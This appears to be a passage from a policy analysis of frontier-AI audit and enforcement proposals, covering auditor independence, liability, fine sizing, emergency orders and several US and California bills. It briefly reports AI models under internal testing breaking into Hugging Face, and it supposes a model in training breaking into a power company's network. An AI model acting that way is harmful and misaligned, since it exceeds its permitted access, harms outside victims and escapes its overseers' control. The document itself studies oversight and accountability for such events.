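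ARI expects the government to run short of time before it runs short of skill, because the number of developers, models and risks will probably grow. Private firms would add capacity, but the scheme would still work if no private market developed.

ARI would never delegate adequacy audits, because the auditor must decide how much risk is acceptable and what evidence is convincing. The regulator will use those decisions when it writes the next standard. A private firm that made them would in effect be making public policy about its own clients.

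Under the draft bill, by contrast, licensed firms would judge adequacy as well as compliance, and would sign an opinion on whether a developer's fixes were sufficient. CAISI would approve each firm's plan beforehand, so officials would have a say in how the audit is done but not in its conclusion.

ARI's position permanently gives the hardest job to the employer that has the most trouble hiring. If CAISI can't recruit people who understand a safety case, its examiners may simply accept the developer's explanation. ARI suggests placing the work in an institution with special hiring and pay powers, such as a national laboratory. Private firms could also gather evidence and give an opinion on adequacy, as long as a public official made the decision and published the reasons.

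| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor? | Who pays? | Who judges adequacy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI, first phase | The government | The government | The government |
| ARI, third phase | The developer picks one firm and the government assigns another | Developers, through a fund the regulator runs | The government |
| Great American AI Act draft | The developer, from a list of licensed firms | The developer | The private firm, using methods CAISI has approved |
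| White House accord | The developer, with no list | The developer | The accord doesn't specify |

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who picks and pays the auditor comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. The regulator licensed the auditors, but each factory chose and paid its own.

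Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. They worked with the regulator to move a random half of the factories to a new system with several changes:

- the experimenters assigned an auditor to each factory at random;
- a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee;
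- independent engineers returned to some factories soon afterwards to repeat the measurements, a procedure known as a back-check;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Back-checks showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

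Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly when the pool paid them, so they evidently knew how to measure smoke correctly.

The factories in the new system also polluted less. Their emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the normal variation between factories. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, which also had the most reason to fear the regulator once it received honest reports. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks, or back-checks without random assignment.

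### Six clients instead of 473 factories

The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that licensing alone doesn't keep auditors honest. It doesn't show that AI evaluators are dishonest now. Reputation probably matters more to a well-known evaluator whose reports other researchers read than it did to an obscure engineering firm. But the size of the AI market makes the conflict of interest worse.

Suppose an auditor has *n* clients that pay equal fees, and can keep one of them by softening a finding. If an inspector catches the auditor, it loses its licence and all *n* clients. Looking only at the money, the auditor gains by softening the finding unless

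chance of being caught > 1/*n*.

An auditor with 100 clients should stay honest if the chance of being caught is just over 1%. With six clients, the chance has to exceed about 17%, and with two, 50%. Pooling fees and assigning auditors at random would largely remove this problem, because an unhappy client could no longer take its business elsewhere.

They would not remove every temptation. An auditor in Gujarat might never see a particular factory again, whereas a firm that audits frontier AI will deal with the same few companies every year. Its employees may also hope to work for one of them. If only two firms can do the work, random assignment can only choose between those two.

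Back-checks would also be harder for some AI audits than for pollution audits. An engineer can put a probe in a smokestack and compare the reading with the auditor's. An inspector of AI audits can just as easily check whether monitoring software was running, or rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model. But nobody can measure how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, so if two honest auditors disagreed about it, a back-check couldn't show who was right. That is another reason to start private firms on compliance audits.

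### Keeping auditors independent

ARI would send all the fees that developers pay to private firms through a fund run by the regulator. This copies only part of the Gujarat system, because in the second and third phases the developer still chooses one of its auditors and can choose a different one next time. The government's examiners, or the firm the government assigns, would have to back-check the chosen auditor's work.

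ARI would also cap the share of an audit firm's revenue that can come from one developer, at a level that accounts for the market's size. The cap would have to be generous. If six developers pay equal fees, a firm that only audits them gets about 17% of its revenue from each, even if it works for all six. A 10% cap would drive out these specialists and leave the audits to large consultancies.

Large consultancies have conflicts of interest that a revenue cap doesn't cover. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Even if Anthropic paid its whole $1 billion to Accenture in equal yearly payments, Accenture would receive $200 million a year, about 0.3% of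 its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could easily afford to lose that. But it also sells AI projects to businesses, and in December 2025 it announced that about 30,000 of its staff would train on Claude. A damaging report on Claude could hurt that business, which is much larger than the evaluation work.

Rotating auditors helps keep them from getting too friendly with the developers they audit, and ARI would rotate government teams as well as private firms. But a new team needs months to learn how a developer works, and the developer may have changed most of its systems by then. If two private firms examine each area of risk, rotation also requires a third that is ready to replace one of them.

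Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. Someone leaving a developer shouldn't immediately audit former colleagues, and an auditor shouldn't be negotiating a job with a company while writing a report on it. But a two-year ban on auditing any developer would exclude some of the best candidates for most of the time their knowledge is current. A ban that covered only the former employer would sacrifice much less of that expertise.

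Accrediting auditors requires deciding what they need to know. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers of certificate, with endorsements for specialities, while ARI would have the government accredit firms separately for each area of risk. Bramwell (2026) points out in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that Illinois has already required an audit by a profession that does not exist. A licensing exam written now might mostly test accounting procedures, because those are already settled.

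Somebody also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit version of the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. In ARI's version, the regulator inspects the private firms itself. One clear advantage is that inspectors who regularly conduct audits can rerun a firm's tests instead of only reading its files. A separate non-profit could hire and change its methods more easily. Neither would be safe from political pressure, judging by the changes at the PCAOB since 2025.

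### Should people be able to sue the auditor?

The draft bill would give a licensed auditor almost complete immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had audited. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that the auditor caused through "willful misconduct". An auditor that carelessly approved a developer's safeguards would therefore be immune if the model then helped criminals shut down a hospital network. A victim relying on the exception would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and could not demand the auditor's documents until the auditor had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

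Congress first wrote this exception for makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The AI bill copies the exception so closely that it still mentions a "covered countermeasure administered to" the victim.

The exception does not cover financial loss. If a cyberattack cost businesses $5 billion but injured nobody, the businesses apparently couldn't sue the auditor, even if it had deliberately falsified its report. CAISI could revoke the auditor's licence, and prosecutors might charge the auditor with lying to a federal agency, but neither penalty would compensate the businesses.

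ARI takes nearly the opposite view. It would accept limited legal protection for private auditors while government examiners are checking the same area, to help the market get started. It thinks that protection should shrink once the public depends mainly on the private audits. ARI says there could be "nothing worse" than a thriving audit market that is immune from liability for its own negligence. It also would not give developers legal protection for passing an audit, whereas Hyperdimensional suggests a safe harbour from liability as one possible reward for certification.

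There is a reasonable argument for giving audit firms some protection from liability. A catastrophe could easily cost more than $1 billion, which a specialist firm with $20 million in revenue could not pay. Insurers might refuse to cover the risk. Good firms might stay out of the market or write reports too heavily qualified to be useful.

The threat of a $5 billion judgment also doesn't make such a firm much more careful than a $50 million one would, since either would bankrupt it. This favours capping damages over granting immunity. Germany caps the damages that the auditor of a listed company owes for ordinary negligence at €16 million, but has no cap for gross negligence or intent. A legislature could set a similar cap for AI auditors and require them to carry insurance up to that amount, which would give the insurer a reason to check the quality of the auditor's work. Brundage and colleagues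 would also limit legal protection to auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice, while trying to avoid leaving nobody liable.

### Are there enough auditors?

The UK's AI Security Institute is probably the strongest public body in this field. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. CAISI has had much less. In 2024 Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million. The draft bill would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, but Congress would still have to pass it and then appropriate the money. CAISI also has more models to test, because the government signed agreements with three more developers in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

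A rough calculation suggests how many examiners the first phase of ARI's plan would need. Take six developers and ARI's five areas of risk, which makes 30 examinations. If each one occupies four people for ten weeks and happens twice a year, the total is

30 × 4 × 10 × 2 = 2,400 weeks of work,

or about 53 people working 45 weeks a year. At $500,000 each, including overheads, they would cost about $27 million. Standing teams at each company, computing power and adequacy audits might double or triple that figure. The $100 million would still cover it, but $10 million would not.

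If Congress provides what the draft promises, CAISI's harder task will be to find and keep the people.

Private evaluators are short of people too. METR has only six staff inside Anthropic. The Accenture partnership could considerably increase the scale of private evaluation. If each company spread its $1 billion evenly over five years, together they would spend $400 million a year, four times what the draft would authorise for CAISI. That money will build capacity to evaluate AI in general, but it can't quickly produce people who know how to examine a frontier developer. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so even skilled auditors may lack suitable tools.

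### The auditors due by 31 December

The six companies in the White House accord have until 31 December to hire an external auditor. Each can choose the auditor, pay it directly, set the scope of its work and decline to renew the contract. Factories in Gujarat had much the same freedom under the old system, but their auditors at least needed a licence and reported to a regulator.

Anthropic has published more than the accord required of its signatories. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Besides METR and Accenture, it is working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. When it announced the deal with Accenture, it acknowledged that nobody has yet settled what evaluators should see, how they should report or who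 should fund them. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better than its own arrangement.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, still considers it far too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants.

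Gyges is right about authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but an AI company can ask its evaluators to leave, which a bank can't do with its supervisors. The argument against METR's independence is weaker. A month after Gyges wrote, METR published its October review, which criticised Anthropic's case on misalignment. An evaluator can have friends at a company and still criticise it in public, though such friendships are a good reason to have a second evaluator without them.

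Audit firms have been asking for rules about who may do these audits. Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent reviews of audit quality. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, warns that careless auditors will undercut careful ones. Both firms would probably benefit from such rules, which could keep out cheaper competitors and new research groups. But the warning about undercutting is right. Gujarat's factories, for example, hired auditors who told them what they wanted to hear.

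Their interest matters more in deciding which qualifications should count. A firm that has spent years checking companies' data security would like an accreditation based on that experience, while a research group like METR would do better under one based on testing models. Desai accepts that the work needs both kinds of expertise and that neither automatically qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system. Without waiting for Congress, the signatories could hire one firm of each kind. They could also pay both through a common fund and ask CAISI to assign them.

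## How would the rules and audit findings be enforced?

The White House accord sets no penalty for a bad audit report, so its signatories could ignore the findings of even excellent auditors. Legislators have stronger options, from making the report public to ordering a developer to shut down a model. Bills in Congress and the California legislature would use most of these options, in very different combinations.

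### Publication and deadlines

The mildest consequence of a bad audit is publicity. The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days. If an attorney general thought one of the largest developers had redacted too much of an assessment, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would decide whether the redactions were justified.

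Publicity hurts a company only if the people who see it can punish the company. A business customer might leave a developer that leaks the customer's data, but it has much less reason to leave over a weak safeguard against biological weapons, since the victims would probably be strangers.

A deadline to fix the problem is stronger. If a licensed auditor tells one of the largest developers that its defences against hacking are inadequate, the original FRONTIER Act gives the developer 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do in response. The auditor then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. The developer must send the main findings and the opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report.

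The bill would fine a developer that missed these deadlines or misrepresented its plans. But it sets no clear fine for a developer that answers truthfully and on time with a plan the auditor considers inadequate. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings when it failed. Without good rules, critical findings could also accumulate under the bill, and officials could have no obvious next step short of an emergency order.

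### How large would a fine have to be?

The Great American AI Act draft and the original FRONTIER Act both allow fines of up to $1 million a day. In FRONTIER, the limit applies to each violation, and every day that a violation continues counts as a new one.

Looking only at money, a fine deters a company when

chance of detection × fine > gain from the breach.

OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, or about $55 million a day, and is probably higher now. At $20 billion a year, a company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

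Suppose the company could release a model 30 days early by skipping a required test, and the new model would add 10% to its revenue, or $5.5 million a day. Ignoring the cost of running the model, the company would gain $165 million. A single violation lasting 30 days would cost it at most $30 million, so it would profit from the violation even if it knew regulators would catch it.

| Chance of detection | Fine needed to cancel a gain of $165 million |
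|---|---|
| 10% | $1.65 billion |
| 50% | $330 million |
| 100% | $165 million |

Audits can partly replace larger fines by making violations more likely to be detected. If they raised the chance of detection from 10% to 50%, the fine could be a fifth as large and the expected penalty would stay the same.

The real calculation is less one-sided, because prosecutors might find five violations instead of one, which would raise the maximum penalty to $150 million, and the company could lose customers in a scandal. But a company that thinks it is in a race may value a month's lead at far more than a month's extra revenue.

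A daily fine is also supposed to make a company stop once someone has found the breach. By then detection is certain, so the company only has to compare one more day's gain with one more day's fine. In this example, it would continue the breach because each extra day brings in $5.5 million and adds a fine of only $1 million.

The same maximum could ruin a smaller developer. FRONTIER's duty to publish and follow a safety framework applies to companies that had more than $50 million in revenue over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A company just above the revenue threshold takes in about $46,000 a day, so the maximum fine is about 22 times its daily revenue, compared with less than 2% of OpenAI's. Capping fines at a percentage of revenue avoids this problem. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's 3% maximum would be $600 million, enough to deter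 the early release if the chance of detection were above about 28%.

### Injunctions

An injunction is a court order requiring the company to comply. If the company disobeys, the judge can hold it in contempt and keep raising the penalty until it complies, so the company can't just budget for the fine. Both House bills let the US attorney general and any state attorney general who has opted into the federal scheme ask for an injunction.

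However, Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* pointed out that, under the Great American AI Act draft, the federal government could freeze a state's lawsuit by filing its own. The original FRONTIER Act has the same rule. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore file a weak case and hold up a state's strong one. The state could resume its lawsuit if a court dismissed the federal case without ruling on the merits, but perhaps not if the federal case ended in a cheap settlement.

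### Government purchases, liability and licences

Because governments also buy AI models, a legislature could bar agencies from buying from any developer with serious unresolved audit findings. The US Defense Department does something similar for cybersecurity, and in November 2025 it began writing security assessments into its contracts. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly lies about its compliance can owe three times the government's losses. But a purchasing ban would put no pressure on a developer that doesn't sell to the government, and an agency that depends on a model may be reluctant to give it up.

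Liability requires developers to compensate their victims. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Under such a law, Hugging Face could have sought compensation from OpenAI after the July break-in, and OpenAI could not have defended itself by saying it never intended the models to break in.

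Liability suits a break-in well because the victim is known and the developer can afford the damages. It doesn't suit a catastrophe, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. Once the possible damage exceeds that amount, the threat of a lawsuit gives the company no reason to prevent anything worse. Khan still sees liability for severe harms as the backstop of the framework that OpenAI proposed in June, and as the hardest part of it to define.

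Under a licensing system, a developer has to satisfy the regulator before releasing a model, whereas a regulator that relies on fines has to prove a breach after it happens. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require prior approval for advanced models. But if the regulator doesn't know what evidence is good enough, it may refuse safe models or approve dangerous ones.

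### Emergency orders

ARI's blueprint includes a narrow power in case officials need to stop a model within hours. Only officials named in the statute could order a developer to stop training or using a model, and they would have to show that the model threatened severe harm. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

The original FRONTIER Act would allow much longer orders. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and it would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding, last 90 days, and be renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court.

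Anthropic has circulated a third version to lawmakers in a draft bill, which leaked in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explained that the bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before stopping a model. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or outside evaluators.

Suppose that at 6 p.m. on a Friday in early November, officials learn that a model still in training at Tarn, the imaginary developer, has broken into a power company's network and is trying to shut it down. Under ARI's design, an official could stop the model that evening and would have until 6 p.m. on Monday to ask a court for more time. Under FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary could keep it stopped until some time in December. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could keep running until a judge had heard the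 case, unless Tarn agreed to stop it.

Longer orders should require better evidence. Suppose an order costs Tarn and its customers $10 million a day, and the feared attack would do $1 billion in damage. A 72-hour order costs $30 million, so it is worth issuing if it cuts the chance of the attack by more than 3 percentage points. A 45-day order costs $450 million, so it would have to cut the chance by more than 45 points. Officials could reasonably issue the 72-hour order on a strong suspicion, but not the 45-day order. That favours ARI's design, as long as a court can hear the case quickly.

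FRONTIER's test is also looser than it sounds. The Secretary may act on an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". But a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, much as in the state laws. Read literally, the bill lets the Secretary act even if the disaster isn't imminent, though a court might read it more strictly.

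Other parts of the FRONTIER design are better. The Secretary could restrict particular users, purposes or channels, for example by cutting off a model's hacking tools while leaving the chatbot on sale. Each order would have to state what the developer must do to get it lifted. If the Secretary had published methods for judging such risks, the order would also have to include an assessment that used them. But a Secretary who never published methods would avoid that duty.

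Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, more than the $5.5 million daily gain in the earlier example. Deliberate defiance could also bring up to 10 years in prison, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills. Executives would have to serve a prison sentence themselves, whereas they can pass a fine on to their shareholders.

### From the Great American AI Act to FRONTIER

Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. The draft backed its private audits with fines and injunctions but included no emergency power. *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)*, from Trahan's office, described joint state and federal enforcement as a way to avoid making the federal government "a single point of failure". But the draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three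 years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Seven weeks later, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act. They had dropped the sections on jobs and research, added emergency orders, and narrowed the block on state laws to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The narrower block would still override the main parts of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

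The incident rules would improve on those laws. A developer would have 72 hours to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. Under these rules, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the July break-in wasn't a reportable incident.

The standard for adequacy is weaker. Licensed auditors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. A model expected to bring $500 billion in benefits could pass with a 10% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is only $100 billion. The disaster could harm people who would not share in the benefits.

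The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the computation and revenue thresholds but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, developers could train dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the Under Secretary would have no power to extend the bill to them.

Most duties in the bill's original version would start a year after enactment. The largest developers would need a licensed auditor a year after the first auditor able to take on a client received its licence. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July.

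Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws and still includes private auditors and a power to block dangerous models. But they call it the least prescriptive of the three main federal bills because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

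Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors describe the act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law.

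The draft is also the first to regulate how fast a developer may advance. CAISI could limit how quickly a company's models grow in ability or the resources that go into building them, and could require a set level of human oversight. In effect, it could ban fully automated AI research. To enforce such a limit, CAISI would need figures that companies can't easily manipulate, which rules out the share of computation used by AI agents.

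Its main weakness is the start date. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most other provisions would not take effect for 18 months. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI would release about eight more models in that time. CAISI would need time to write standards and hire evaluators, but Congress could bring in the simplest duties sooner, since a company can give evaluators a desk and a list of its models within weeks.

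Schiff's MONITOR Act would combine a government licence with private auditors, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Schiff had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). The licence would make the private auditor's opinion matter much more than it would under FRONTIER, because a favourable one might be worth billions of dollars to the client. It would therefore also matter more who picks and pays the auditor.

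SAFE is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and allied groups set out three minimum conditions: binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. SAFE meets all three, but the revised FRONTIER Act does not meet the first.

### The Senate talks

One Senate proposal would create an AI Safety Board with access to models for 45 days before release. At OpenAI's 2026 pace of a new model every 2.3 months, that is nearly two-thirds of the time between releases. The board could avoid delaying most launches by starting its review on an unfinished version, but it would then have to check that the finished model was no more dangerous.

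Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill of their own. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the bill would create a duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block some models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published any text, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

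Other members of Congress favor different approaches. A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban artificial superintelligence. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, has called for "constant oversight" of frontier models by the government and independent experts.

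None of these bills will become law in 2026, as Hashim and Irwin (2026) predicted in October in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. Bills that haven't passed will expire when a new Congress begins on 3 January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers but will still need some Republican votes.

### California's new bills

California could move sooner. In December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act. It would require developers to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally or releasing it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The state would assign evaluators to large developers, so no company could pick a lenient evaluator. The Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release.

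A second bill, SB 27 from Senator Josh Becker, would require independently verified monthly reports on how developers divide their computing power among reducing risk, research and serving customers. The same office could limit the computing power used for frontier research and require a minimum share for safety.

Both bills would give demanding duties to an agency that usually handles earthquakes, floods and fires. It would have to compete with CAISI and the developers to hire people who can judge a training run. If Congress passed a law like the Great American AI Act, that law could override much of both bills.

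| Proposal | Standard | Auditor | Power to block a release | State law | Start and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Developers' frameworks, with federal minimum requirements | Private firms with a CAISI licence | No emergency power; courts can issue injunctions | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft, June 2026; its core became FRONTIER |
| FRONTIER Act, original | Developers' frameworks, with federal minimum requirements | A private firm every year; also a licensed one at the largest developers | Emergency orders of 45 or 90 days | Overrides laws on transparency, audits and incident reports | Most duties a year after enactment; in committee since July |
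| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | Licensed private firms | Yes | Keeps stronger state laws | Trahan's bill, without Obernolte |
| SAFE AI Act | Government safety standards | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes, by the Commerce Secretary | Keeps stronger state laws | Emergency orders almost at once, most duties after 18 months; discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | A federal licence for each advanced model | Private verification organisations | Yes; no release without approval | Keeps stronger state laws | Introduced 3 December 2026 |
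| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | A duty to design against catastrophic risk | In dispute | Yes, subject to a court challenge | Overrides state AI laws | No published text in September |
| California AB 1 | Developers must assess and address severe threats | Evaluators assigned by the state | Yes, including training and internal use | Is a state law, which Congress could override | Introduced December 2026 |

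### What the companies want

OpenAI endorsed FRONTIER's independent audits in September but backed only parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that this was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for outsiders to assess developers' work. OpenAI's June framework would have required CAISI to evaluate models before release but would not have let it block them.

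Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, accept independent evaluation and maintain a strong security programme, a spokesperson told AFP, as reported in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

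Critics objected to the bill because evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Bullock warned that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The Commerce Department could also never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, and the bill would override state laws that might have done so. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the bill would require a judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from allowing it.

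Hashim says the draft's provisions on security, escapes from test environments and automated AI research are better than FRONTIER's. Anthropic's head of federal affairs has said the company will revise the language on state laws. Still, the draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own view of how fast AI is moving, because Congress would have to pass another law every time the standards needed to change.

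Microsoft asked for more in its December policy paper, calling for legal limits on the most dangerous abilities and government evaluation of advanced models. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wrote that industry standards "aren't enough on their own".

### Would enforcement cause too much delay?

A review before release can hold back useful models along with dangerous ones. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws helps people fix them, and a six-week wait delays those fixes.

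Companies already wait for officials, which partly answers the objection that a licence would cause delays. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's licence as a formal version of what the Trump administration does now. A statute with published criteria and a deadline could be quicker than an informal arrangement in which a developer doesn't know what officials want.

Legislators then have to decide what happens if the reviewers are late. Under OpenAI's June framework, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan points out that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity, since an understaffed agency would miss the deadline and the model would be released untested. Barring release until officials finish would make the public safer but give an understaffed agency little reason to hurry. A compromise would be to allow the agency one short extension if it gives written reasons.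 The developer could then release the model unless a court or an emergency order stops it.

### Could politicians misuse the power to block?

An official with the power to stop a model could use that power against a company that had criticised the president, or spare one that had donated money. This worry has had a real basis since the June export control directive against two Anthropic models. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft to protect itself after a "capricious" executive branch had targeted it.

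Requiring a judge to approve every order before it takes effect, as Anthropic proposes, would prevent most of this, but it could also leave a dangerous model running during the court proceedings. ARI's 72-hour limit seems better because it lets a necessary order take effect at once and still puts a spiteful one before a judge within days. Written findings would also help, as would FRONTIER's requirement that Congress receive a copy of every order.

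FRONTIER would also make its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That rule might make companies safer from political pressure than they are now, but officials could still try to avoid it by citing a different reason, such as ordinary export policy.

None of these safeguards deals with officials who don't enforce the rules against companies they favour, because a court can strike down an improper order but usually can't make an official issue one. Independent auditors and state attorneys general matter more in these cases because they can act when federal officials won't.

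### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Compliance costs burden small developers the most. The sponsors of the FRONTIER bill respond that it places more duties on larger developers. One sponsor, Representative Scott Franklin, said "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

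If anything, the original FRONTIER Act goes too far in exempting newcomers. A company must exceed both the revenue and spending thresholds to enter a higher tier. A start-up that had spent $10 billion on development but earned less than $50 million in three years would have to publish basic reports and disclose serious incidents, but would not need a safety framework or an audit.

MONITOR's licence could hurt new companies more than established ones, because an established company can keep selling its existing models while it waits for approval, and a new one has nothing else to sell. The regulator could reduce this disadvantage by publishing its tests in advance and paying for a small company's first review. Fines that rise with revenue would also help, because FRONTIER's flat maximum favours the largest companies.

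### Developers abroad and models anyone can download

The original FRONTIER Act would cover a foreign developer that sells in the United States, because it applies to any company operating in interstate or foreign commerce. Collecting a fine from a company with no American assets would be difficult. Officials could still try to keep the company out of the American market, as the European Commission can in Europe.

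Openly released models are harder to control. FRONTIER's emergency orders would cover modified versions of a model and bind anyone who knowingly worked with the developer to evade the orders, but they would not bind someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights. For these models, only a check before release works. FRONTIER requires a developer to file a new report when it releases a model's weights, but not to get approval. SAFE and MONITOR would let officials stop the release.

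Rules for American developers can reduce the danger from models that are not yet on sale, even while Chinese companies keep publishing models that anyone can run. Some opponents conclude from the Chinese releases that binding American developers is pointless, but the break-in at Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was testing internally. An American rule on monitoring those tests would have helped whatever anyone did in China. A rule that delays releases is harder to justify, because a rival a few months behind could use a 45-day review to catch up. Evaluators who already work inside the company, as SAFE proposes, could shorten that delay by doing most of the testing before the model was ready to sell.
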